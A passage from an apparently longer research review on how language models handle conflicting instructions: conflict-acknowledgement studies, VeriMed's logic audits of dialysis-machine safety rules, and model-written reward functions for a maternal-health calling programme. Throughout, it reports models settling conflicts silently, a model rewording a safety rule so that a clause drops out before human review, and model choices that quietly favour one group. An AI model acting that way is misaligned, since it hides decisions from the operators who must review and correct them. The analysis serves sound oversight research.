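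How often a model acknowledges conflicting instructions depends heavily on the test. Geng et al. tested conflicts between a system message and a user, and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o acknowledged 12% of them, compared with 2.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He et al. tested single conflicts within a user's request, and the same version of GPT-4o acknowledged only 2%, compared with 18% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An operator looking for the model that is more open about conflicts would therefore choose GPT-4o based on the first study and Claude based on the second.

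None of these studies tested the largest commercial models of 2026. Tests by He and colleagues show some progress within one model family. Claude 3.5 Sonnet acknowledged conflicts in 32% of requests that contained one or two, and the later Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in 45%. However, larger models don't always disclose more. Balp-Straffon and colleagues found comments about the conflict in 4.1% of replies from Gemma 4 31B, a lower share than from the smaller Gemma 4 E4B.

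### Naming a conflict doesn't settle it

A model's mention of a conflict may not show which instruction it will follow. In Geng and colleagues' test, when GPT-4o acknowledged the conflict, it followed the system's constraint in 47.9% of replies, satisfied neither constraint in most of the others, and almost never followed the user's. Llama 3.1 8B followed the user's constraint in half of the replies that acknowledged the conflict, even though the system message was supposed to take priority. In Balp-Straffon and colleagues' tests, Gemma 3 27B often commented on the conflict, but the system message had almost no effect on which instruction it followed.

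Laddha and colleagues found that models followed the earlier of two conflicting instructions more often in replies that flagged the conflict. Qwen 3 models followed the earlier instruction in 33% of the replies that flagged the conflict and in 13% of those that didn't. For Qwen 3.5, the figures were 44% and 28%. The researchers compared different replies, so the result is only an association. Flagging may change the choice, or the scenarios that lead a model to flag a conflict may also make it more likely to follow the earlier instruction.

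A message therefore has to tell the fire officer which rule the model followed, as well as that two rules conflict. When Qwen3.5-27B received five instructions to run different tools, for example, it listed all five and explained that it would follow the user's instruction because that one was the most immediate and explicit. An operator can read that reason and might disagree with it.

### When the order of the rules matters

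Laddha and colleagues found that when one message contained two conflicting, arbitrary instructions, models followed the first 72% to 95% of the time. Order seems to have mattered much less for the roles Lee and colleagues used. Reversing the order of the roles moved the average stance by only 0.105 points on the four-point scale, and 52.5% of the answers that leaned towards one role leaned towards the first.

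But that average hides larger effects in individual pairs. Each figure below is an average stance over about 900 answers.

| Role A (−2) | Role B (+2) | Stance with A first | Stance with B first | Position that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Seller | −0.99 | −0.17 | First |
| Risk-seeking | Risk-averse | −0.55 | 0.09 | First |
| Introvert | Extravert | −0.25 | −0.01 | First |
| Affirming | Challenging | 0.32 | 0.38 | First, slightly |
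| Conservative | Progressive | 0.34 | 0.02 | Second |
| Duty-based morality | Utilitarian | −0.25 | −0.55 | Second |
| Helpful | Cautious | 0.38 | 0.13 | Second |
| Quantitative | Plain | 0.62 | 0.56 | Second, slightly |

The effects of order largely cancelled out, because the first role gained in four pairs and the second gained in the other four. The shift for the buyer and seller was 0.83 points, between a fifth and a third of the distance between models that had only one of the two roles. The average answer still favoured the buyer in both orders, and in most pairs order changed how strongly the models favoured a role but not which role they favoured.

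The pairing of a helpful assistant with a cautious one comes closest to a choice about safety. The average answer leaned towards caution whichever role came first, and more so when the cautious role came second. A hospital couldn't infer from this which of its two door rules a model would follow, because both require some kind of caution.

In the three kinds of conflict that He and colleagues examined, models were more likely to satisfy a constraint when it came later. Laddha and colleagues found the opposite, even though both studies tested conflicts within one message. Pandey found effects in both directions in one study. Moving the skill closer to the task made all three models follow it more often in conflicts over facts and procedures, but had the reverse effect in conflicts over format.

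One possible explanation is that order matters most when the model has no other reason to choose. Another is that answers about roles can blend both sides, which leaves room for a small shift, while a model that writes to one folder has to pick a side. Later constraints may have won in He and colleagues' test because a contradictory sentence at the end of a long request may look like a correction, while two adjacent lines may not. These are all hypotheses, since the studies used different models, tasks and measures, and none varied only the strength of the model's preference.

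An experiment on safety rules could do that by presenting pairs of rules in both orders. The pairs would range from those in which neither rule is obviously more important, such as two different people to call first, to those in which one clearly is, such as saving a life and protecting furniture. If the first explanation is right, the effect of order should shrink as the difference in importance grows.

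### Explanations for the silence

Some models may not detect a conflict unless something prompts them to look for one. This probably explains much of small models' failure to report conflicts. Llama 3.2 3B averaged only 43.8% in He and colleagues' detection test, worse than random guessing. Missing conflicts could also explain why Claude reported a conflict more often when there were more to detect.

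But failure to notice conflicts can't be the whole explanation. In Lee and colleagues' study, 58% of answers mentioned at least some tension, but fewer than half of those said the roles were incompatible. The guiding prompt's success is weaker evidence, because the prompt told GPT-4o to look for conflicts as well as report them. GPT-4o could find most of the conflicts with that prompt, but it may not have noticed them when it didn't report them.

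Reasoning traces could help separate what a model notices from what it tells the user. If a model writes in its trace that two rules conflict but leaves this out of its reply, it noticed the conflict. Laddha and colleagues kept the traces from more than a dozen models but scored only the replies, so they may already have the data for this comparison. A trace that doesn't mention the conflict would be harder to interpret, since it may not record everything that affected the answer.

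Training may also discourage disclosure. If the people or programs that grade a model's answers prefer finished work, the model will learn to produce it, and mentioning a conflict may lower its reward. OpenAI's IH-Challenge training, for example, gives no credit for reporting a conflict. This too is a hypothesis. To test it, researchers would have to compare the same model before and after such training, or train two copies, one with a reward for disclosure and one without.

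An assistant also has good reason not to interrupt someone who wants an email to ask about a contradiction in the request. People contradict themselves in small ways all the time, and an assistant that questioned every loose phrase would be tiresome to use, as the false alarms in He and colleagues' test illustrate. This is a much weaker reason to leave a conflict out of the report once the work is done, and it hardly applies when the conflict concerns a locked door in a fire.

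Claude 4.5 Sonnet's behaviour suggests that models may not separate these two cases well. In requests with one or two conflicts, it stopped to ask four times as often as it resolved the conflict and told the user. A door controller needs to resolve the conflict and report it, because it has to act at once and the duty desk needs to know what it did. An operator could ask for this in the system message and require a line of text with every door command. Before trusting the messages, the operator would have to test whether current models comply reliably, both with and without a conflict.

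## Translating the safety requirements of a dialysis machine into logic

A model that translates safety rules into logic chooses between conflicting rules once, inside a formula, whereas a model that controls a door can report its choice each time two rules conflict. The people responsible for the rules depend largely on automated checks to find the choice in the formula. Hall and Eiers built VeriMed, which runs such checks on the safety requirements of a dialysis machine. It found ambiguous wording and most of the faults planted to test it, but two rules that conflict only in some situations can pass all of its audits.

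### From 64 sentences to one formula

A dialysis machine pumps a patient's blood past a membrane, which lets waste pass into a fluid on the other side. Mashkoor's *The Hemodialysis Machine Case Study* describes such a machine and its safety requirements to give researchers a realistic problem for formal methods. Hall and Eiers took 64 requirements from that description.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated all 64 requirements in a single batch. The prompt included a fixed list of 85 variables, some true or false, such as whether the alarm is on, and some numerical, such as the fluid's temperature. Because every formula uses the same list, the solver can detect when two requirements concern the same alarm.

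Of the requirements, 39 have the form "if P, then Q". For example, a rule that the alarm must activate if an extra infusion (a bolus) is running and has exceeded 400 mL becomes

(bolus_active and volume > 400) → alarm_active

The other 25 have no "if" part and apply at all times. If C stands for background facts, such as that flow rates can't be negative, the joint formula is

M = C and rule 1 and rule 2 and … and rule 64

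M describes the machine at a single moment. Hall and Eiers acknowledge that this only approximates rules about time, such as one that requires a pump to stop and stay stopped.

### Four questions for the solver

VeriMed audits the translation by sending four kinds of query to the solver Z3. In the table, P is a rule's trigger and Q is the action it requires.

| Audit | Query | Meaning of the answer | Result for the dialysis rules |
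|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | M | If unsat, the rules can never all hold | Satisfiable |
| Vacuousness | C and P | If unsat, the rule never applies | All 39 triggers can occur |
| Violatability | C and P and ¬Q | If unsat, the background facts already prevent any violation | All 64 rules can be broken |
| Redundancy | M without the rule, and P and ¬Q | If unsat, the other rules already prevent any violation | 2 of 64 are redundant |

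For a rule with no "if" part, the last two queries use the negation of the whole rule instead of "P and ¬Q", and the vacuousness audit doesn't apply.

The infusion rule would be vacuous if C limited every infusion to 300 mL, because the volume could never exceed 400 mL. It is violatable if C allows a state with 450 mL infused and the alarm off. It would be redundant if another rule already required the alarm at 350 mL. The vacuousness and violatability audits test each rule only against the background facts, so they can't detect interactions between rules.

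### Testing whether two translations agree

The audits take the translation as given. To find out whether a sentence has more than one plausible translation, VeriMed has the model translate it five times and compares the results. In the example of the 33 to 40 °C limit on dialysis fluid, the translations are these three formulas, where *t* is the temperature:

- 33 < *t* < 40
- 33 ≤ *t* ≤ 40
- 33 < *t* ≤ 40

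To compare two formulas, *a* and *b*, the solver runs two queries:

C and *a* and ¬*b*

C and *b* and ¬*a*

The formulas are equivalent if both queries are unsatisfiable. If *a* is the first formula above and *b* the second, the first query is unsatisfiable, because every temperature strictly between 33 and 40 also satisfies *b*. The second query is satisfiable at exactly 33 and 40, so a test in only one direction could miss the difference. The solver also returns a value at which the translations disagree, which an engineer can discuss much more easily than a pair of formulas.

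This test flagged 12 of the 64 requirements. For each of the 12, VeriMed then showed the model the differing formulas and had it reword the requirement until new translations agreed, which they did in every case.

Hall and Eiers applied the same two-way test to 256 altered requirements, with faults modelled on reports of real dialysis incidents, comparing each with the original translation. The test detected 249 of them, or 97.3%. In a second experiment, they wrote one faulty version of each requirement by hand, and the test detected 63 of 64. Every faulty set in that experiment remained satisfiable, so the consistency audit caught none of the faults. The two-way test's detection rates depend on having a correct original for comparison, which a hospital translating its rules for the first time doesn't have.

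### When the model rewords a rule

The same model rewords a flagged requirement and translates the new version, so agreement among the new translations doesn't show that the rule kept its meaning. In one original requirement, a pump doses anticoagulant, which stops blood from clotting, "at the set rate or set volume". The reworded version uses "at exactly the set rate" and drops the set volume. Mashkoor's description includes both a continuous rate and a separate bolus volume, which staff should give as required because clotting can cause blood loss. A strict reading of the new rule could forbid that bolus.

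VeriMed shows the reworded requirement to a person, who can edit it. But by then the translations agree and the new wording looks more precise than the old, so a reviewer who doesn't compare the two wordings closely could easily approve the change.

Another rewording comes close to settling a conflict between two safety rules. One rule sets the limit for the machine's air-in-blood detector at 0.2 mL when the flow is "0 to 200 mL/min", and another sets it at 0.3 mL when the flow is "200 to 400 mL/min". Hall and Eiers treat this as an ambiguity about whether each range includes 200. But if both do, the rules conflict at that flow rate. The reworded rules assign 200 to the lower range, so the 0.2 mL limit applies. This is more cautious and makes little practical difference, but the model decided which safety rule applied before any person had reviewed the decision.

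### A pressure alarm that can never sound

One of the two rules that VeriMed flagged as redundant is an alarm for low pressure in the venous line, which returns blood to the patient. If the pressure falls below a lower limit, the software must stop the blood pump and sound an alarm. A second rule says that the pressure is always at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit. If *v* is the pressure and *l* the limit, the two rules can be written, in simplified form, as

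Alarm rule: *v* < *l* → (pump_stopped and alarm_active)

Distance rule: *v* ≥ *l* + 22.5

As long as the distance rule holds, *v* can't be less than *l*, so no state triggers the alarm rule. The solver therefore can't find a state that breaks it, and the audit reports the alarm rule as redundant.

A redundant rule is usually harmless because other rules already cover what it requires. But the distance rule doesn't require an alarm when the pressure is low. It only requires that the pressure never be low, which no software can guarantee for a patient. Hall and Eiers call redundancy a signal for review and suggest that an engineer check whether one of the rules is too strong.

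Mashkoor's description suggests that the distance rule is too strong as translated. During treatment, the machine automatically moves the lower limit closer to the actual pressure, by up to 2.5 mmHg every five minutes, but always keeps a minimum distance of 22.5 mmHg. In that context, the rule most naturally tells the machine how far it may raise the limit:

limit_adjusted → *v* ≥ *l* + 22.5

If the pressure is 80 mmHg and the lower limit is 50, the machine could raise the limit to 52.5. If the pressure then dropped to 40, the alarm would have to sound. Under the other reading, the pressure can't drop to 40.

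Hall and Eiers don't say which reading is correct, so this is an inference from Mashkoor's text. If it is right, the two rules did not conflict in English. The translation turned an instruction about adjusting the limit into a statement that always holds for the patient's pressure, which gave the distance rule priority over the alarm.

The other redundant rule seems to have the same problem. It requires the machine to divert the dialysis fluid away from the filter if the fluid's conductivity, a measure of its salt content, goes outside the permitted range. Another rule says that the conductivity must be between 12.5 and 16.0 mS/cm. Mashkoor lists that range among the treatment parameters that staff set before dialysis begins. If the range is instead read as a fact about the fluid itself, the conductivity can never leave it, so the protective rule never applies.

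The model may be only partly responsible for the problem with the pressure rule. Its formulas had to describe a single moment using a fixed list of variables, which may have had no way to express that the machine was adjusting the limit. Whoever designs such a list can decide which requirements take priority without realizing it.

Repeated translation didn't reveal the problem. The distance rule isn't among the 12 requirements that produced different formulas, so the model evidently read it the same way in all five samples. The test can find a second reading only if the model sometimes chooses it. If a sentence has two readings and the model chooses its favourite with probability *q*, independently each time, the chance that all five samples agree is

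*q*⁵ + (1 − *q*)⁵

This is about 59% when *q* is 0.9 and about 95% when *q* is 0.99, so a strong learned preference for one rule over another would look like a clear requirement.

### The door rules pass all four audits

The hospital's door rules show how a real conflict can get through VeriMed's audits. As before, *s* means smoke, *p* means that a pharmacist is opening the medicine-store door, and *k* means that the door is locked. Rule A is s → ¬k, rule B is ¬p → k, and there are no background facts. A rule passes an audit if at least one state satisfies the query, so the proof needs only one example for each:

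| Audit | Query | A state that satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | A and B | No smoke, no pharmacist, locked |
| Vacuousness of A | s | Smoke, pharmacist, unlocked |
| Vacuousness of B | ¬p | No smoke, no pharmacist, locked |
| Violatability of A | s and k | Smoke, pharmacist, locked |
| Violatability of B | ¬p and ¬k | No smoke, no pharmacist, unlocked |
| Redundancy of A | B and s and k | Smoke, no pharmacist, locked |
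| Redundancy of B | A and ¬p and ¬k | Smoke, no pharmacist, unlocked |

The last two rows contain the conflict. With smoke and no pharmacist, a locked door breaks A and an unlocked door breaks B. But the redundancy audit counts each state as evidence that the broken rule is useful, and the consistency audit passes because the solver can choose a night without smoke.

The solver finds the contradiction only when someone adds the facts of the bad night:

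A and B and s and ¬p

This query is unsat, so A and B together imply s → p, meaning that a pharmacist is at the door whenever there is smoke. Nobody wrote that rule, and no door controller could enforce it. The dialysis formulas have the same flaw when they imply that a patient's pressure never drops below the limit.

The audits give the same clean result if the model adds an exception to either rule without flagging it, so they can't distinguish a translation that preserves the conflict from one that resolves it.

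One of Hall and Eiers's planted faults seems to be a similar case. The original rule requires the machine to disconnect the filter and sound an alarm when the dialysis fluid is below 33 °C, and the faulty version requires the opposite. Another rule still requires the machine to separate the filter from the fluid when the temperature is outside its limits. On a plain reading, the faulty rule conflicts with this one whenever the fluid is too cold. But the set of rules remained satisfiable, presumably because the solver could set the fluid temperature higher.

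An undetected conflict can also undermine later checks. VeriMed uses M to check answers to questions about what the machine must do in a given scenario. It accepts an answer if this query is unsat:

M and scenario and ¬answer

In the door example, suppose there is smoke and no pharmacist. M already contradicts this scenario, so the query is unsat whatever the answer is. By this test, "unlock the door" and "keep the door locked" are both verified answers, and someone who checked only one of them would get a meaningless formal guarantee.

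### Rules that must hold whatever happens

The consistency audit lets the solver choose the smoke and the pharmacist's whereabouts as freely as it chooses the position of the lock. A real controller can choose only the lock. A specification is realizable if some system can satisfy it whatever its environment does. For a single moment at the door, the difference is:

Consistent: for *some* s and p, there is a k that satisfies A and B.

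Realizable: for *every* s and p, there is a k that satisfies A and B.

The door rules are consistent but not realizable, because no value of k works when there is smoke and no pharmacist. Adding an exception to either rule makes them realizable.

Engineers have used realizability checks for years, and the checks find conflicts between safety requirements. *Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) applied one to a robot that helps people dress. Researchers translated 146 requirements, without a language model, into FRETISH, a restricted form of English that NASA's requirements tool FRET converts into logic. One rule requires the robot to confirm a command immediately if the command is ambiguous or there is a risk. Another requires the robot to use more than one mode of communication before confirming if background noise is overpowering. The robot can't follow both rules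 when there is a risk and the noise is overpowering, and the checker reported this conflict.

The researchers proposed replacing the first rule with one that requires several modes of communication before any confirmation. The new rule no longer requires the robot to confirm. Under FRET's definition of "before", a robot that stayed silent would comply. The paper includes both versions, so a reader can see which requirement was dropped, but it doesn't report whether the revised set passed the check.

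Realizability checks also have practical limits. The checker ran out of time on some groups of the dressing rules, and most of the problems it reported came from missing assumptions about the robot's starting state. Chakraborty and colleagues also ran the check separately for each category of requirement, so it couldn't find conflicts between categories, such as between a safety rule and a communication rule.

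Someone must also decide which quantities the system controls. In the dialysis example, the patient's pressure comes from the environment. If the machine can change the alarm limit at any time, it can satisfy both pressure formulas by lowering the limit whenever the pressure falls, and the alarm will never sound. If the limit stays fixed between adjustments, no machine can guarantee the distance between the pressure and the limit. The rules are then unrealizable, and only this version would alert an engineer to the problem.

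Some checks that need less computation fall between consistency and realizability. Jéron, Markey and colleagues (2020), in *Incremental methods for checking real-time consistency*, study two of them. One, partial consistency, compares pairs of rules. If both rules can be triggered together with either one satisfied, there must also be a run in which both are triggered and both are satisfied. In a formula about a single moment, this means asserting both triggers at once, the same query that exposes the door conflict. The 39 conditional dialysis rules would need 741 such comparisons (39 × 38 / 2). Jéron and colleagues point out that checking pairs doesn't guarantee that the whole set is consistent.

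The other check, rt-consistency, requires that any run that hasn't yet broken a rule can continue without breaking one. It would detect the door conflict if both rules gave the controller a second to respond, because there would then be a moment when a violation was inevitable but hadn't happened yet. If both rules apply instantly, the check passes, because the violation occurs at the same moment as the smoke, and every run without a violation can continue with smoke-free nights. So whether the check finds the conflict depends on how the translation handles a small delay that the English rules may not mention.

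Finding a conflict also doesn't determine how to resolve it. *ACoRe* (Carvalho, Degiovanni and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that searches for repairs to conflicting specifications. For a mine pump that must run when water is high and stop when there is methane, the program can produce both repairs that engineers had proposed by hand. Both are logically consistent, but when both dangers are present, one keeps the pump off, which risks a flood, and the other turns it on, which risks an explosion. The program favours repairs that stay close to the original specification, regardless of which danger is worse.

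### When the model has to translate a conflict

The dialysis requirements could all be satisfied at once, and Hall and Eiers didn't search them for conflicts that arise only in particular situations. Their results therefore don't show how often a model translating two conflicting rules keeps both, adds an exception or drops one. No published study appears to have measured this for safety requirements.

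*Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's translations of robot requirements with reference answers and judged 77.8% of them correct in meaning. That method needs a correct answer for each requirement, but a pair of conflicting rules may have several defensible translations. *LLM-based Satisfiability Checking of String Requirements by Consistent Data and Checker Generation* (Chen, Babikian and colleagues, 2025) included contradictory requirements, but these concerned text, such as the format of an email address. It tested whether models could recognize that no text would satisfy the requirements, not which requirement a model would sacrifice.

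The closest evidence comes from a very small test in Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026), in *LTLGUARD*. The researchers had Qwen2.5-14B translate three statements: every request must be granted, requests will not be granted, and some request will be made. The first two are compatible if nobody ever makes a request, so the third does the same job as asserting smoke and no pharmacist. The correct translation is

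G(request → F granted) and G(¬granted) and F(request)

where G means "always" and F means "eventually". A solver reports that this is unsatisfiable.

Andresel and colleagues then tried five rewordings of the second statement. In one version of their system, the six wordings produced three kinds of result:

| Wording of the second statement | Translation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "requests will not be granted", "requests are not granted" | Forbids grants, as intended | The solver finds the real conflict |
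| "no request shall be granted", "requests shall not be granted" | Forbids requests | The solver finds a conflict, but between the wrong statements |
| "requests are never granted", "requests will never be granted" | Correct formulas, joined by "or" instead of "and" | The conflict disappears |

When "or" joins the formulas, a system has to satisfy only one of the three. A different version of the translation system correctly used "and". These look like translation errors, not signs that the model preferred one statement, but they show that a small change in wording can remove a conflict from a specification. The test used one small model and one set of abstract statements, so it can't show how often this happens with real safety rules.

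When the system detects a conflict, it shows the engineer which requirements clash and also sends that information back to the model, which tries to remove the inconsistency. If the model does this by weakening one rule, the next consistency check will pass.

VeriMed's repeated translations probably wouldn't reveal such a change either, because the model receives one requirement at a time for those but all 64 together for the final translation. With only the pharmacy rule in the prompt, nothing suggests an exception for smoke, so the five translations could agree perfectly. The model might add the exception only when the fire rule is in the same prompt. An experiment could test this by translating each rule alone and then beside a conflicting one, and using the two-way test to check whether the rule's formula had changed.

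## Turning two health-programme priorities into one reward function

A reward function is code that gives each outcome a number, and a planning program searches for the decisions with the highest total. When two requirements conflict, the program still finds a highest total, and the arithmetic determines which requirement takes priority. The conflict never appears as a contradiction, whereas a solver can find one between rules written in strict logic once someone gives it the right facts.

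*Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) studies reward functions that a language model writes for a health programme with too few staff to phone everyone. The priorities concern who gets help first and compete for a limited number of calls, whereas conflicting safety rules can demand opposite actions. The study's percentages therefore don't apply to safety requirements, but arithmetic can hide a priority there in the same ways.

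### Choosing whom to call

ARMMAN, a non-profit organisation in India, sends pregnant women and new mothers automated voice messages with health advice. Many stop listening, so health workers phone a limited number each week to encourage them to listen. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes the planning program that began producing the weekly call list in April 2022. The program counts a mother as engaged in a given week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds.

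The program treats the task as a restless multi-armed bandit, a model named after slot machines. Each mother is an "arm", and calling her is a "pull". The bandit is "restless" because a mother may start or stop listening even when no one calls her. The default reward is 1 for each week a mother is engaged and 0 for each week she isn't, so the program tries to maximize the number of engaged weeks.

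An exact solution would take too long to compute, so the program ranks mothers by a score called the Whittle index. A mother's index is the smallest bonus the program would have to earn for not calling her to make that as good as calling her. The program calls the mothers with the highest indices.

A new reward function changes this ranking. Suppose only one call is left, and one mother has an index of 0.10 and another has 0.15. With the original reward function, the second mother gets the call. If the new one counts the first mother's engaged weeks double, her index rises to 0.20 and she gets the call instead.

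A health worker who can't program could ask a language model to write the new reward function. This is still research. *Balancing Act* tested it only in simulation. In the 2026 account of the deployed system, the system uses the default reward, and model-written rewards are mentioned as later work.

### Two ways to write "and"

One request in *Balancing Act* is "Prioritize low-income beneficiaries and older beneficiaries". Let *s* be 1 if a mother is engaged, *L* be 1 if she has a low income, and *O* be 1 if she is older. Adapting an example from the paper, a model could write either of these:

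Product: *s* × *L* × *O*

Sum: *s* × *L* + *s* × *O*

The table shows the reward for an engaged week under both, and under a third version explained below.

| Mother | Product | Sum | *s* × (*L* or 3 × *O*) in Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income and older | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Low income only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Older only | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The product rewards only mothers who meet both conditions, while the sum rewards any mother who meets at least one and counts those who meet both twice. The health worker did not ask for either arrangement. Suppose 600 mothers have a low income, 300 are older, and 90 are both. With the product, at most 90 mothers have any priority, so if the program can make 210 calls, the reward gives no guidance on the other 120. With the sum, 810 mothers have some priority.

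This is partly an ambiguity, because "and" can mean people in both groups or people in either. But the sum also gives the two conditions equal weight and ranks mothers who meet both ahead of everyone else.

The prompt could influence which version the model writes. In the tests based on ARMMAN data, the prompt's one worked example is "Prioritize agents that are older and rich", translated with a logical "and", which has the same effect as the product. That is a fair reading of the example, but a model that copied the pattern for "low-income beneficiaries and older beneficiaries" would give no priority to anyone who met only one condition.

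The third version in the table follows an example in the prompt for the study's made-up data. In Python, "x or y" returns x unless x is zero. An older mother therefore gets a reward of 3 if her income isn't low, but only 1 if it is. Reversing the two terms would give her 3 in both cases. This position effect comes from the programming language, and few health workers would spot it in the code.

### What the model chose on its own

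Verma and colleagues compared their method with the Decision-Language Model, an earlier method by Behari and colleagues in which a language model both writes the reward functions and chooses among them. The model writes four functions, and a simulation estimates how much engagement each would produce in every income, education and age group. The model then picks the function that best fits the request and uses it as a starting point for four more. Verma and colleagues ran five rounds, which gave 20 candidates. The prompt required the model to answer with a fixed sentence containing only the number of its choice, so the model could not mention which group it had favoured.

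The researchers used Gemini Pro and 12 paired requests, each of which prioritized a high or low value of two features. They ran every request on 15 simulated instances, each with 2,100 people and 210 calls a week for 12 weeks. The ARMMAN tests used real data on how mothers behave without a call, but the researchers had to make up the effect of a call because the records contained too few calls to estimate it well.

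The model's choices varied widely, and some strongly favoured one of the two groups although the requests gave both equal standing. In many other cases, the model passed over a candidate that would have been better for one group without making the other worse off. Some of these choices harmed a group that the request had asked it to prioritize. Strongly favouring one group puts a hidden priority into effect, whereas passing over a better candidate is a poor choice that no trade-off required.

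On the ARMMAN instances, the percentage gains of the two prioritized groups added up to 6.2 on average. But the group that did worse lost 5.3% compared with the default reward, so the request to prioritize both groups left it worse off.

### Adding a fairness clause to the request

Prioritizing one group can also take calls away from people the request doesn't mention. In one simulation, a request to prioritize low-income mothers reduced engagement among highly educated ones. The researchers therefore tried adding a clause asking for minimal change in how engagement was distributed across the other features. They compared the model's own choice with an external selector's on the 12 paired requests and six single ones.

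| Who chooses | Fairness clause | Gain for prioritized groups (%) | Unintended shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | No | 6.809 | 0.302 |
| Model | Yes | −0.254 | 0.276 |
| External selector | No | 13.131 | 0.316 |
| External selector | Yes | 15.364 | 0.099 |

The shift is an "earth mover's distance", which measures how much engagement would have to move between brackets, and how far, to restore the default distribution. When the model chose the reward function, the extra clause eliminated the gain and barely reduced the shift. The programme achieved neither aim, although someone who read the request would assume that it now balanced both.

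The rise in the selector's gain is odd, because adding a second aim usually reduces the gain on the first. The standard errors were 0.86 and 0.94, so part of the rise may be chance. In a similar test, with a clause asking for high total engagement, the selector's gain for the prioritized groups followed the more usual pattern and fell from 13.1% to 8.9%, while the loss in total engagement shrank from 5.4% to 3.9%.

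### Choosing by a stated rule

The selector, which the researchers call an adjudicator, first scores every candidate against each clause of the request, then combines the scores using a welfare rule that the user has chosen. For example, candidate X might score 0.9 on the low-income clause and 0.2 on the older-mothers clause, while candidate Y scores 0.5 on both.

| Welfare rule | X | Y | Winner |
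|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the scores ("utilitarian") | 1.1 | 1.0 | X |
| Product of the scores ("Nash") | 0.18 | 0.25 | Y |
| Lowest score ("egalitarian") | 0.2 | 0.5 | Y |

The health worker can read this rule, disagree with it and change it. If the model chose instead, the rule would probably favour the total over an even split. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) had 20 models allocate work directly, and most put efficiency ahead of equality.

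Users can also give the clauses different weights, but some balanced outcomes are out of reach for any weighted sum. Add a candidate Z that scores 0.2 and 0.9, and give the clauses weights *w* and 1 − *w*. The totals are

X: 0.2 + 0.7*w*

Y: 0.5

Z: 0.9 − 0.7*w*

Whatever the weights, either X or Z scores at least 0.55, so a weighted sum never chooses Y, although both the product and the minimum would. This is a limitation of fixed weighted sums. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that developers typically use them to train language models on conflicting objectives.

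A rule doesn't always produce the result its name suggests. On the ARMMAN instances, the sum rule produced a combined gain of 21.5% and a gain of 2.2% for the group that did worse. The minimum rule produced gains of 11.5% and 2.1%, so it reduced the combined gain by nearly half without helping the group it should have protected. These figures count only the most extreme bracket of each feature as "low" or "high". When the researchers counted the two most extreme brackets, the group that did worse gained 0.3% under the minimum rule and lost 1.2% under the sum rule.

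### How much a wrong score can cost

The scores are estimates, so the selector may choose the wrong candidate. Verma and colleagues prove a limit on the loss. Suppose every estimated score lies between α times the true score and 1/α times the true score, where α is at most 1. In the worst case, the errors understate the best candidate by a factor of α and overstate the chosen one by 1/α. The chosen candidate's true welfare is then still at least α² times the best candidate's, so the relative loss, or regret, is at most

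1 − α²

If α is 0.9, the selector loses at most 19%.

The guarantee covers combined welfare, so one group could lose much more than 19%. It compares the chosen candidate only with others in the same pool, and it requires every score to be positive. The researchers' simulated scores can be negative because they are changes from the default. A candidate that scores −0.3 and −0.4 has a product of 0.12, while one that scores 0.2 and 0.5 has a product of 0.10. Unless someone rescales the scores first, the product rule would choose the first candidate, which harms both groups.

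### What the selector leaves hidden

A language model still influences the scores. In the main version of the method, it writes a separate reward function for each clause, and the selector uses those functions to judge the candidates. The model therefore helps determine who counts as "low-income" or "older". The prompt for the made-up data explicitly leaves such choices to the model.

In one sample from the paper, the request is to focus on young mothers, but the model's function rewards feature 7, having completed sixth to ninth grade. This is a failure to carry out the request, not a ranking of priorities. If the selector scored with such a function, it would apply the stated welfare rule correctly to the wrong group of people.

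The researchers also tried a scorer that needs less computation, in which the model rates each candidate from 1 to 5 on each clause. With the product rule on the ARMMAN instances, the combined result was a loss of 0.7%, and the group that did worse lost 9.9%. Both figures are worse than when the model chose a candidate itself, so an explicit rule is of little use if the scores it combines are poor.

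The pool of candidates can also hide a priority. The model writes all 20 and picks the starting point for each new round, so its preferences can shape the pool before the selector chooses from it. For example, if every candidate multiplies the two conditions, no welfare rule can select one that adds them.

Training can make the choice even harder to notice. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses pairs of candidate functions to train models to write reward functions for the same kind of health programme. Whoever picks the better function in each pair teaches the model a trade-off that later users may never see.

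### Newer methods and the missing weight

Gemini Pro is an old model, and a current one would probably make fewer mistakes such as rewarding the wrong feature, though nobody appears to have repeated the 12 paired requests on the leading models of 2026. However, better programming can't recover the relative weight of the two priorities if the user never gave it.

*VORTEX* (Xiong and Tambe, 2025) keeps the health programme's original reward and has Gemini 2.5 Pro write only a small bonus for the preferred group. A program simulates the result, describes the change in words and asks the model to adjust the bonus. The users never state how much total engagement they would give up for the preference. The paper proves that the method reaches a Pareto-optimal result, where neither aim can improve without making the other worse. The proof assumes that the model's bonus corresponds to "some implicit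 scalarization weight", which is a relative priority between the two aims that no person has stated. Users can still look at the outcome and ask for another round.

The request in the experiments was to "slightly prefer" a group of mothers. The researchers' prompt turned this into a target of 50% coverage, a number that wasn't in the request. When the preferred group was low-income mothers, their share of the calls rose from 22% to 75%, which seems more than slight. A sample log for older mothers lists coverage of 53.3%, already above the target, but still includes a recommendation to increase the bonus "to reach 50% coverage".

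Other designs make the choice easier to inspect. *ERFSL* (2026) has a model write a separate piece of the reward for each requirement, test each piece alone and then search for the weights. A reviewer can check that every requirement has its own piece. This check is useful because *Application of LLM Guided Reinforcement Learning in Formation Control with Collision Avoidance* (2025) warns that models may leave out key elements when several objectives interact. The search in *ERFSL* starts from weights that put all the pieces on a similar scale, which is convenient but doesn't mean that the requirements matter equally.

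Even a stated weight may not have the intended effect. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training language models with rewards that weighted three aspects of quality 3:1:1. The weights did not steer a Llama model at all. They had some effect on Qwen2.5 14B, but not always in the intended direction. The people who set the weights therefore also need to check the resulting behaviour.

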